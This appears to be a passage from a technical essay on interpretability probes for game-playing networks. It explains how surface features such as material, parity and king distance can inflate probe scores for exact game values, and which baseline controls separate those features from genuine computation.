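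The most interesting feature is parity, meaning whether the number of horizontal and vertical steps between the pieces is odd or even. An ordinary move is one step, so it changes this distance by one. If the distance is even on White's turn, it is odd on every one of Black's turns from then on. A piece can capture only from a distance of one, so in this case only Black can ever capture.

This explains why parity matters so much when the two animals are equally strong. White may be closer to the opposing den and still lose, because the route passes squares where Black would capture. None of these endings is a draw. Tigers and lions complicate the rule because they can leap over the rivers, and their trees are larger. A leap along the board crosses three squares of water and moves the animal four squares, an even number, so it breaks the alternation.

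Parity is a surface feature because it can be computed from the two positions alone, but it behaves differently from a piece count. It reverses when one piece moves a single square, and it doesn't grow or shrink steadily with distance. Some of the other features resemble the rule of the square. For example, "Unopposed" compares how quickly the two pieces can reach the squares around a den, so it gives the outcome of a race without playing it out. A baseline with only the distance between the pieces would miss both kinds of shortcut.

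### Nim and Connect Four

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Neither player owns any pieces, so there is no material balance to exploit. Three piles of 0 to 7 counters give 511 positions, excluding the empty board. Garrido Merchán checked them all and found that the player to move wins 448, so always guessing "win" is still 87.7% accurate.

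The exact rule uses the exclusive-or of the three pile sizes. When the sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move loses if every column has an even number of 1s, and wins otherwise. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 are 001, 010 and 011, with no 1s in the first column and two in each of the others, so the player to move loses. Piles of 2, 2 and 2 also total six counters, but the middle column has three 1s, so the player to move wins.

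In Nim, seeing only two of the three piles hardly helps predict the result, because whatever their sizes, exactly one of the eight possible sizes of the third pile makes the exclusive-or zero. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, contrast this with chess and Go, where the visible part of a board usually still correlates with the value of the full position.

Even Nim has shortcuts. Every lost position has an even total number of counters, because the last binary column of the pile sizes must contain an even number of 1s. Predicting a loss whenever the total is even correctly identifies all 63 losses and 256 of the 448 wins. Its balanced accuracy is 78.6%, compared with 50% for a constant guess. Positions with two equal piles and an empty third are always lost, and they account for 21 of the losses. Predicting a loss for these positions and a win for all others gives an ordinary accuracy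 of 91.8%.

The term "surface feature" is also hard to apply in Nim. The exclusive-or can be calculated from the piles without considering any moves, so the term literally covers it, and nothing is left to count as value computation. It is sensible to count the individual pile sizes, their total and comparisons between piles as surface features, and the exclusive-or of all three piles as the computation of interest. The rules for king and pawn against king raise the same problem, since enough of them together determine the exact value. Researchers should therefore list the surface features before the experiment and claim only that a network computes something beyond that list.

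The exclusive-or isn't difficult for a network in principle. For two binary digits a and b, Garrido Merchán gives the identity

$$\operatorname{XOR}(a,b) = \operatorname{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\operatorname{ReLU}(a+b-1),$$

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of a and b can do this by itself, but two such units can. Learning it from games is another matter. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and found that on larger boards its value network often did no better than random guessing. A failed probe on such a network could simply mean that the network never learned the rule.

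The number of discs on a Connect Four board does not indicate who is ahead. Two players take turns dropping discs into the columns of a board seven wide and six high, and the first to get four in a row wins. Discs are never captured, so the first player is to move when the number of discs is even, and the second when it is odd. Fixing the disc count therefore also fixes the side to move.

The disc count becomes a more serious shortcut if the label is a solver's score instead of a win, draw or loss. The solver used in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) gives faster wins higher scores. With m discs on the standard board, a move that wins immediately scores (43 − m)/2, so the highest possible score is about 18 after 6 discs but about 1 after 40. A probe could predict much of the variation in score size by counting discs. Using only the sign of the score avoids this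 problem.

Other surface features in Connect Four are the number of discs each player has in the centre column and any three in a row with the fourth square open. Garrido Merchán used a board four wide and five high, on which three in a row wins, and had a language model write every weight of a network, without any training, so that the network followed a short list of tactical rules. The network needed stored corrections in only 751 of 104,399 positions (0.72%) to play perfectly. This result concerns choosing moves, and the same rules might predict the exact value less well. A baseline for Connect Four should still include immediate threats, because a disc count alone would miss them.

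## How a probe reads the result from surface features

A probe's only input is a network's activations, so it can use material or king distance only if it can compute them from those activations. A linear probe can compute a feature only if some weighted sum of the activations gives that feature. For material, even a weighted sum of the network's raw input is enough.

### Material as a weighted sum

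Suppose the input has one number for each piece type, colour and square, equal to 1 if that piece stands there and 0 otherwise. That makes 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. With v_t for the points of piece type t and q for a square, White's material balance is

$$\Delta = \sum_t v_t \sum_q \bigl(x^{\text{White}}_{t,q} - x^{\text{Black}}_{t,q}\bigr).$$

The weights are therefore +9 on all 64 inputs for a white queen, −9 on all 64 for a black queen, ±5 for rooks, ±3 for bishops and knights, ±1 for pawns and 0 for kings.

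A probe with three classes can turn this sum into a prediction. Let its row for "win" be these weights times a positive number a, its row for "draw" all zeros, and its row for "loss" the negative of the first. With constants −c, 0 and −c, the three scores are

$$z_{\text{win}} = a\Delta - c, \qquad z_{\text{draw}} = 0, \qquad z_{\text{loss}} = -a\Delta - c.$$

The probe predicts a win if Δ > c/a, a loss if Δ < −c/a, and a draw in between. With a = 2 and c = 1, the thresholds are ±0.5 points, so it predicts a win for any lead. For a one-pawn lead, it assigns probabilities of 72% to a win, 27% to a draw and 1% to a loss. On an equal mix of the twelve endings from Haworth's table, with White to move, this probe would be right 61.5% of the time. Always answering "win" would be right 57.6% of the time, and a lookup by signature would be right 74.7% of the time.

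Training can find better weights than the usual piece values. If a bishop counts 0.7, a knight 0.4 and the threshold for a win is 1, the probe correctly classifies bishop and knight against a bare king as a win (1.1) and two knights as a draw (0.8). The usual values can't separate these endings at any threshold, because both pairs of pieces are worth six points. But a weighted sum can't match the most common result for every material signature. With Black to move, king and pawn against king is usually won, but adding a rook to each side makes a draw the most common result. If the weights for the two rooks are equal and opposite, they cancel, and the probe gives both endings the same answer.

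The same reasoning applies to any layer whose activations h determine the inputs linearly, x = R h for some matrix R. A weighted sum w·x of the inputs is then also a weighted sum (Rᵀw)·h of the activations. Averaging the vectors of the 64 squares also preserves material. The average of the 64 white-queen inputs is the number of white queens divided by 64, so it keeps the number of queens and discards their positions.

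### The viewpoint of the labels and of the board

A material lead for White helps the player to move only if that player is White. Let Δ be White's material minus Black's, and let τ be 1 with White to move and −1 with Black to move. The material balance from the mover's point of view is then τΔ. This is a product of two quantities in the input, and a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them.

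Take the earlier position with a white king on e1, a white queen on d1 and a black king on e8, and call it P. Let P′ be the same position with the queen on d8 and belonging to Black. The side with the queen wins whoever moves. Let f be the probe's score for "win" minus its score for "loss", with labels from the mover's view. The board contributes one amount to f and the turn contributes another, so whatever the weights are,

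$$f(P, \text{White}) + f(P', \text{Black}) = f(P, \text{Black}) + f(P', \text{White}).$$

The mover wins both positions on the left and loses both on the right. To classify all four correctly, a probe would need a positive total on the left and a negative one on the right, which is impossible, so it can classify at most three correctly. This is the same exclusive-or as in Nim, since the mover wins exactly when the queen's colour matches the side to move.

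The difficulty disappears if the network marks pieces as the mover's and the opponent's. A weight of +9 on the mover's queen and −9 on the opponent's then gets all four positions right. But with labels from White's point of view, the same network has the opposite problem:

| Board stored as | Labels from White's view | Labels from the mover's view |
|---|---|---|
| White's and Black's pieces | balance is a weighted sum | balance must be multiplied by the turn |
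| mover's and opponent's pieces | balance must be multiplied by the turn | balance is a weighted sum |

Leela turns the board before the first layer, but not every chess network does. The networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) receive positions in FEN, a text notation that marks pieces as White's or Black's and records the turn in a separate field. One of these networks learned to predict the winning chances of the player to move. Knowing which pieces belong to that player helps with this task, so the network probably computes this in its early layers. A probe for the exact value, with labels from the point of view of the player to move, would then improve between the input and those layers. In the example with the queen, accuracy could rise from 75% to 100% without look-ahead.

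Researchers have measured how much a probe's accuracy depends on whose viewpoint the labels take, though for the contents of the board and not for the result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move lists from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They found that linear probes could read the board accurately if the labels for each square were "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player to move. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reports that a linear probe with the labels "black", "white" and "empty" reaches an accuracy of 0.74, below the 0.80 of a simple predictor that uses only who placed each disc and ignores flips. With the relative labels, the probe reaches 0.99 and the simple predictor only 0.81. According to Karvonen,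 Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, earlier work found the same pattern in language models trained on chess games, where linear probes succeeded only with the relative labels.

A low score can therefore be as misleading as a high one. A probe for exact values may fail when the labels give the result from White's point of view, but succeed on the same activations when they give it from the point of view of the player to move.

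### The distance between the kings

King distance is harder to read than material. Each king occupies one square, so a weighted sum of the inputs gives one number for the first king's square plus another for the second's. The distance between the kings can't be written as such a sum. If one king is on a1 or h1 and the other is on a3 or h3, they are two moves apart when they share a file and seven when they don't. As with the queen, any weighted sum must give the two same-file positions the same total as the two different-file positions, but the true distances add up to 4 and 14.

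A linear probe can learn how far the black king is from the edge by giving the right weight to each of the 64 squares the king could occupy. In king and pawn against king, it can also read how many moves the pawn needs to promote, which depends only on the pawn's rank. A king's distance from the promotion square depends on both the king's square and the pawn's file, so the probe can read it from the input only if the pawn is always on the same file.

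A single layer of a transformer can make the distance readable. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a design in which the output of an attention head for square i is

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\bigl(x_j W^V + a^V_{ij}\bigr).$$

The attention weights α determine how much each square j contributes, and the vector a^V is learned separately for every pair of squares. If a head puts all its attention on the square of the opponent's king, the output for the mover's king includes a vector that depends only on where the two kings stand. That vector can encode the distance between the kings, and a linear probe on the next layer could read it.

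The design permits this, but the trained network may not do it. Monroe and Chalmers found a head in the first layer that always attends to the opponent's queen, so a similar head for the king is plausible. Most heads in their network follow the way a particular piece moves, for example by attending to squares a bishop's move away.

A probe trained on king and pawn endings could improve after the first layer because the network has computed distances that the probe can read, even though the network hasn't followed any line of play. This could happen even when the probe averages over squares. The average of the raw piece inputs contains no information about where the kings stand, but once the network has stored the distance in one square's vector, the average can include it.

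### Three explanations for a good score

A probe that predicts exact values well may be reading surface features, the network's own estimate of the result, or the exact value. These explanations can overlap because the estimate depends partly on material, and all three agree in easy positions.

The best-known evidence about material comes from *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), which studied a training run of a million steps. For each concept with a continuous value, McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000. The labels were chess concepts, not exact game values.

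A longer version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that probes could read each player's piece count at every layer, including the input, and at every stage of training. The difference between the two counts became readable only after training and was easier to read in deeper layers. This is surprising because the difference is a weighted sum of the inputs. McGrath and colleagues attribute it to the penalty they put on probes for using many inputs. The two players usually have similar material in real games, so a rough count from a few squares is probably enough to estimate either player's total but too crude to estimate the small difference between them.

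Here the score for a plain material count rose with training and depth. Researchers often take such a rise as a sign that the network is computing something, but a similar curve for exact values would be compatible with a probe that reads only material.

Material also influenced AlphaZero's evaluations early in training. McGrath and colleagues predicted the output of its value head from the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Relative to a pawn, the fitted weights approached the usual piece values after 128,000 training steps. In a second model, which used six broader concepts from Stockfish, material and space had a detectable influence after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 and became important from about 32,000. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik looked at games between versions from different stages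 of training before seeing these results. He thought the network had only a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps and a solid one at 32,000. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version.

AlphaZero is an old convolutional network, and today's transformers may learn in a different order, but the general problem remains. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from a confounder, and that testing on new positions doesn't help because the confounder predicts the label there too. They write that researchers typically deal with confounders by intervening, such as by altering the input or the activations, but that the right intervention isn't obvious when concepts are entangled. Baseline probes can at least measure how well a suspected confounder, such as material, predicts the label by itself.

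A concept that a probe can read does not necessarily influence the network's moves. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained probes for 172 chess concepts in Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of a chosen strength. The probes' accuracy hardly changed between the settings for players rated below 1100 and those rated 2000 or more.

The second explanation, that the probe reads the network's own estimate, is most likely to hold in the last layers, just before the value head. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined BT4, a fifteen-layer Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained sparse replacements for the parts of each layer to break its computation into thousands of features. Only 30 features per type of replacement are active on any one square, so a person can look at the positions that activate a feature, guess what it stands for and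 test the guess with a rule.

Two features in the last layer track the network's evaluation. Lin and colleagues call one "high value" and expect it to be active on every square of the board when the predicted value is above 0.8. They expect the other, "low value", to be active when the predicted value is below −0.8.

| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| High value | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Low value | 83.1% | 77.7% |

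Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares covered by the rule where the feature is active. The "high value" feature is inactive on more than half of the squares its rule covers, possibly because BT4 divides the same information among several features. A probe can add these features together, so it might recover the estimate better than any single feature would.

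These percentages compare the features with the network's prediction on positions from Lichess games. They don't show how often the position was really won. If BT4 rated a drawn position above 0.8, as an older Leela network did in one of Haque and colleagues' endgames, the "high value" feature would probably be active, and a probe relying on it would label the position a win.

BT4 also contains features that a probe could use to count material. Lin and colleagues found one feature in the first layer that detects the mover's pawns and another that detects the opponent's knights, both with 100% precision and recall. A probe that scores well on a later layer could therefore be using piece counts, the network's estimate of the position's value, or both.

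The estimate depends on more than piece count. In a middlegame position that Monroe and Chalmers discuss, Black can trap a white rook, and their network gives Black a 40.3% chance of winning. If they remove the white pawn that makes the trap possible, Black's chance falls to 17.1%, even though removing the pawn improves Black's material balance. There is no tablebase for this position, so nobody can say which evaluation is closer to the exact value. But a probe that reads the estimate could predict exact values better than any prediction from material, even if the network has not determined any of them.

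The meaning of the estimate also depends on how the network was trained. Leela's value head learns from game results, whereas Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16's evaluations after a 50-millisecond search. They converted its scores into winning chances with a fixed formula that turns a 3-pawn advantage into 75%. The exact value of such a position is still a win, a draw or a loss.

A high probe score on ordinary positions is weak evidence for the third explanation, that the network has determined the exact value, because the value head's estimate is usually right on those positions too. The informative positions are those where that estimate is wrong and surface features don't reveal the answer.

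## Baseline probes and what each one rules out

A baseline probe measures how well the same label can be predicted from something other than the trained network's activations. Its input is a few surface features, the whole board, or the activations of a network not trained on chess. Another control keeps the trained activations and replaces the labels. Every comparison should use the same training and test positions, because otherwise a gap between two scores could come from differences in the data.

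### Baselines that see only surface features

The weakest baseline has no input. It always predicts the most frequent label in the training set or, if the score is log loss, the overall shares of wins, draws and losses. If a probe beats it, something in the activations correlates with the result, but that could be the number of queens. Researchers often fix this baseline at 50% accuracy by balancing two classes. For each of its 172 concepts, *Playing Dumb* collected up to 5,000 positions with the concept and up to 5,000 without it, then cut the larger group to the size of the smaller. McGrath and colleagues also balanced their yes-or-no concepts, and rescaled accuracy so that a constant guess scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. Balancing and rescaling make scores easier to compare but don't remove the confound. Even in a set with equal numbers of wins, draws and losses, the winner may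 be a rook ahead in most of the wins.

A signature lookup predicts the result from the material signature and the side to move. Training it means counting how often each result occurs for each combination, and its accuracy approaches the A_{M,T} defined earlier. A probe that beats it on a large test set must be using where the pieces stand. The lookup is weak on rare endings. There are 1,001 signatures with seven pieces alone, so 100,000 positions spread evenly over them would leave about 50 for each signature and side to move. For a combination that never occurs in training, the lookup falls back on the overall shares of each result.

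Logistic regression on piece counts handles rare endings better than the lookup does. Its inputs are ten counts, one for each player's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, plus the side to move. The counts and labels must both be from White's point of view or both from the mover's. With plenty of data for every signature, the regression can't do better than the lookup, but it can generalize from common rook endings to one that was absent from its training data. A probe should therefore beat whichever of the two does better on the test positions.

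The next baseline adds 64 inputs for each king's square and separate inputs for distances, which a weighted sum of the square inputs can't produce. Useful distances include those between the kings, from each king to the edge, and from each king to any pawn's promotion square. The running-pawn rule alone added 27 percentage points in king and pawn against king, so leaving such features out would make the probe look better than it is.

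A probe that beats this baseline uses information outside the list of features, but that information may still be simple. In rook against rook, for example, neither piece counts nor king distances show whether a rook is undefended. Adding an input for whether the mover can take an undefended piece would be easy, and would probably raise the baseline a good deal on random endgame positions.

### Baselines that see the whole board

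Any list of features leaves something out, so a stricter baseline is a probe trained on the network's own input. McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on AlphaZero's input as well as on its layers, to see what the network's computation adds. The input has 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers and each layer has 16,384, so a probe on a layer also has more than twice as many weights to fit.

If a probe on a layer beats a linear probe on the raw board, the network has put the result into a form that is easier to read. One attention head that computes the distance between the kings could be enough for that. So although the raw-board probe gets the position of every piece as input, it can't replace the baseline with hand-made distances, and either baseline can succeed where the other fails.

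A model with a hidden layer can learn by itself to compute distances from the pieces' squares. *Classification of the Chess Endgame problem* (2021) trained neural networks of this kind on king and rook against king, alongside decision trees and logistic regression, using only the coordinates of the three pieces. For a fair comparison, the board model should have about the same capacity as the probe. A linear probe with three classes that reads one layer of AlphaZero has 3 × 16,384 = 49,152 weights. A board model with 768 inputs and 64 hidden units has the same number in its first layer, plus 192 for the three output scores. Matching the number of weights doesn't guarantee equal capacity, but it avoids the most obvious mismatch. If the probe has hidden layers, the experimenter can train the same design on the board.

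A probe that beats this baseline benefits from processing that a small model couldn't learn from the same examples. This is much stronger evidence than beating a piece count.

### Can a board model simply learn the tablebase?

One objection to using board models as baselines is that the exact value is a function of the board, so a large enough model with enough examples can learn the entire table. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. Garrido Merchán describes networks that contain such a table. They read out a precomputed distance to mate, and they force mate within 16 moves from all 175,168 legal positions with king and rook against king, and within 10 moves from all 144,508 with king and queen against king. No probe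 on Leela's activations could beat a baseline like that, so failing to beat it would not be evidence about Leela.

The usual reply is that a baseline shouldn't be the best possible model of the board. It should have the same capacity as the probe and learn from the same number of positions, so that the only advantage left to the probe is the work the network has already done. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give this idea a precise form using V-information, a measure of how much a limited predictor can extract. Let V be the family of functions the probe can choose from, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains about the result Y after seeing a representation R is

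$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\bigr],$$

the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach. If V contained every function, no layer could ever do better than the raw board. With a restricted V, a layer can do better.

This definition assumes that training finds the best function in V, so it does not depend on the amount of data. In real experiments, data is limited and the amount affects the results. Hewitt and Liang recount a study by Zhang and Bowman (2018) in which probes on an untrained language network tagged parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on trained ones. When the probes had fewer training examples, those on the trained networks were clearly more accurate. A researcher probing for exact values could likewise plot the scores of the probe and the board model against the number of training positions.

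The objection is more serious for smaller endings. King and rook against king has 28,056 positions, excluding mirror images, so a board model trained on half of them has trained on positions very similar to nearly every test position. Seven-piece endings have about 4.2 × 10^14 positions, so a small model trained on a million of them can't memorise the table and has to generalise. Clearly beating that model is more informative.

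### An untrained copy of the network

An untrained copy of the network has the same architecture but random weights. The researcher runs the same positions through it and trains the same probe on its activations, preferably for several random initializations. If the probe does better on the trained network, training made the difference, so the architecture and the number of activations can't fully explain the probe's accuracy.

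Random layers can be a surprisingly strong baseline. Their nonlinear units combine the inputs in thousands of arbitrary ways, and a linear probe can sometimes use those combinations to compute a distance or a product that it couldn't compute from the board directly.

The strength of this baseline also depends on the network's input. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) used linear probes to identify the piece on each square in models that read games as move text. The probes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.973 to 0.998 in the trained models. In randomly initialised copies, they were 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces and about 0.82 for empty squares. The gap is large because a model that reads moves has to reconstruct the board, which a model with random weights doesn't do.

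A network like Leela gets the board as input, so even an untrained copy passes on most of the information about material. McGrath and colleagues could use probes to read each player's piece count from an untrained AlphaZero. A probe for exact values on an untrained Leela would therefore probably perform about as well as the material baselines, perhaps better.

### Shuffled labels

A researcher can also keep the trained activations and give the probe false labels, most simply by shuffling the real ones across all positions. Repeating the shuffle many times gives the range of scores that chance produces. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used 999 shuffles for each comparison when probing a language model for properties of a game board. A real score higher than all 999 would occur by chance at most once in 1,000 times. McGrath and colleagues used a similar control, training the probe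 to predict a random number for each position.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averaged ten shuffles and, for numerical labels, reported the error reduction,

$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with the true labels}}{\text{error with the shuffled labels}}.$$

Error reduction would suit a probe for depth to mate. If the probe's predictions were off by 3 moves on average, compared with 6 for a probe trained on shuffled depths, the error reduction would be 0.5.

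A probe that only counts queens would pass all these tests. Shuffling the labels removes their link to material and to every other feature, so it can't show which feature the probe was using.

### Selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's score came from the probe's own ability to memorise. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word then keeps wherever it occurs. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task. The probe has to recognise the word and remember its label. They define selectivity as

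$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{true labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control labels}}.$$

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, they found a large difference between two probes that looked equally good:

| Probe | True labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer hardly improves accuracy but lets the probe memorise most of the random labels. Reducing it to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to stop networks from memorising, didn't reliably help.

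Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity on the second layer was 31.4. On an untrained network placed over ELMo's word vectors, the probe reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes rely more on recognising individual words where those words are easier to identify. Comparing layers of a chess network poses the same difficulty with material, which may be easier to read in some layers than in others.

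In an endgame experiment, the closest equivalent of a word is the material signature. One could assign each combination of signature and side to move a random result, shared by all its positions, and measure how well the probe learns these labels. A linear probe that only weighed material would have high selectivity. It would score well on the true labels, because more pieces are usually better and a handful of weights captures much of the pattern, and badly on the random labels, which have no such pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but for exact values that would be a mistake.

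*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another problem with selectivity. The probing method it introduced reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap gave it the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The proposed explanation is that selectivity assumes the representation doesn't help a probe learn random labels, when it does help if it makes words easy to tell apart. Activations that make the signature easy to identify would lower selectivity in the same way.

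### Controls that keep the link to material

A better control for exact values keeps the link between material and the result but breaks the others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did something similar for language models. Its probes predicted whether patching a hidden state (copying it into another run of the model) would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain.

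One control gave the same random label to all states at the same position in the chain. Another shuffled the real labels, but only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the true labels than with this shuffle. The average gap was 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

In chess, an experimenter would shuffle the results only among positions with the same material signature and side to move. White would still win two thirds of the rook and pawn against rook positions with White to move, but the wins would be assigned to those positions at random. The most a probe could learn from these labels is the share of wins, draws and losses for each signature. Its score would approximate what the same probe could achieve from the signature alone, and any further accuracy with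 the true labels would have to come from where the pieces stand. The experimenter could also require the positions in each group to have the same distance between the kings, as long as the groups stay large enough for the shuffle to change many labels.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed an AlphaZero-style network for Hex, a game in which players fill cells until one of them connects two opposite edges. The labels recorded whether the board contained a useful template such as the bridge, a pattern of two pieces that the player can always join even if the opponent moves first. These are not exact values, although perfect-play programs exist for small Hex boards. As a control, the researchers moved each cell to a random place, using the same rearrangement for every board, and trained a probe on the network's activations for the scrambled boards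 with the original labels. The scrambled boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex. Accuracy was higher on the real boards, especially for templates already connected to the edges, where completing the pattern wins the game.

Scrambling a chessboard like this would leave all the piece counts unchanged, so subtracting the scrambled score would cancel much of the effect of material. But it would also put pawns on the back rank and kings next to each other. The network was never trained on such positions, and part of the gap between the two scores could come from the unusual activations they produce.

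### What activations add to the baseline features

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can mislead when the two are right about different positions. For example, a layer might mark the positions where material gives the wrong answer but record nothing about material itself. A probe on that layer would do worse than a piece count, so the difference would be negative, even though the layer contains the information the researcher is looking for, which is information about the game value that material doesn't provide.

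This could happen in a real chess network. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's scores for material, threats and piece imbalance became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations through the early layers, then much harder in later ones. The later layers may have discarded the information or stored it in a form that a sparse linear probe can't read.

Hewitt and colleagues solve the problem by giving the baseline features to both probes. Let B be the features and h the activations. Ordinary subtraction and conditional probing are then

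$$\text{subtraction} = \text{Perf}(h) - \text{Perf}(B), \qquad \text{conditional} = \text{Perf}([B;h]) - \text{Perf}([B;0]).$$

The brackets mean that the probe receives both lists of numbers, one after the other, and 0 is a list of zeros in place of the activations. Because both probes already have B, the activations only get credit for what they add. If performance is the log loss with its sign reversed, conditional probing estimates

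$$I_V(h \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, h),$$

the number of bits by which the activations reduce uncertainty about Y once a probe from family V has the features.

The choice of method changed the results for language models. With subtraction, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in RoBERTa's later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the input faded, and the rest survived much deeper into the network. In ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the difference between the layers.

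For exact values, B would contain the piece counts, the side to move, the king squares and the distances. As an invented example, suppose the mover wins 55% of the test positions, draws 30% and loses 15%.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent class, or overall shares | 55.0% | 1.41 bits |
| Piece counts and side to move | 82.0% | 0.66 bits |
| The same, with king squares and distances | 88.0% | 0.46 bits |
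| Activations | 90.0% | 0.44 bits |
| Activations and all the features | 90.5% | 0.41 bits |

Material and the kings alone give 88% accuracy and remove 0.95 of the original 1.41 bits of uncertainty. An accuracy of 90% is therefore only 2 percentage points above this baseline, though it is 35 points above 55%. Adding the activations removes another 0.05 bits, about 3.5% of the original amount. Simple subtraction would have given only 0.02 bits.

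The importance of an average gain of 0.05 bits depends on how it is spread across positions. Over 10,000 test positions, it adds up to 500 bits. That total could come from 200 positions where the features give the correct result a probability of 15% and the activations raise it to 85%, a gain of 2.5 bits each. This would be worth following up, because the activations would be correcting the features where the features are most misleading. The total could also come from a slight improvement everywhere, such as from 80% to 83%, which another surface feature missing from B could easily explain. Listing the positions with the largest gains would help distinguish these cases.

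### Probe accuracy and playing strength in Stockfish

No published study seems to have compared probes for tablebase or solver values with this set of baselines. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) comes closest. Its probe for pinned pieces scored well above board, untrained-network and random-label baselines. A study of simpler concepts does test whether subtracting a baseline makes probe scores more meaningful.

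Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, studied the small neural network that Stockfish 15.1 uses to evaluate positions. They sampled one million positions from Lichess games and probed the network after its second layer. The first layer is linear, so the input is still easy to decode there, and after the second layer the network splits into separate paths for different numbers of pieces. Their probes were a linear ridge classifier, the decision-tree method LightGBM, and a neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units.

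One study measured how much a concept matters to the engine by removing all positions with that concept from the training data and training a new network on the rest. Each new network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data. The study measured the concept's importance by the new network's loss in Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength.

| Concept withheld from training | Elo lost |
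|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Withholding a concept from training changed the network's piece values roughly as expected. The network trained without examples of a one-sided queen advantage assigned the queen a value about half a pawn lower.

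Probe accuracy was a rough guide to importance. It was highest for the queen advantage and lowest for the five dark-square pawns, a concept Pálsson and Björnsson invented because it should be irrelevant. But probe accuracy was almost identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, even though withholding the bishop pair did about twice as much harm as withholding the knight pair.

They then checked whether probe accuracy matched a concept's importance more closely after they subtracted the probe accuracy of another network, either an untrained one or one trained without the concept. The table gives the correlation with importance and, in brackets, the average error in Elo points when they predicted a concept's importance from its probe result.

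| Probe | Accuracy alone | Minus untrained network | Minus network trained without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.69 (9.61) | 0.64 (10.48) | 0.83 (5.68) |
| LightGBM | 0.68 (9.77) | 0.67 (10.15) | 0.87 (5.83) |
| Neural network | 0.73 (8.84) | 0.72 (8.90) | 0.92 (3.68) |

Subtracting the accuracy of the network trained without the concept helped with all three probes, and raised the neural probe's correlation from 0.73 to 0.92, while subtracting the untrained network's accuracy didn't help with any.

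All these correlations come from six concepts. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the accuracies alone don't establish a relationship. The improvement is consistent across the probes, but they share the same six concepts and Elo figures, so they aren't three independent tests. Pálsson and Björnsson call for more concepts and caution that removing positions may also remove other useful knowledge.

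The concepts are also poor stand-ins for exact values. Four of them are purely about material, and anyone can read all six off the board without looking ahead. An untrained network probably preserves much of this information, which may be why subtracting its score helped so little. For exact values, an untrained baseline could still show how much of a probe's success comes from random mixing of the input. The study also measures a concept's importance by how much it helps the engine play, which is different from whether the network computes it.

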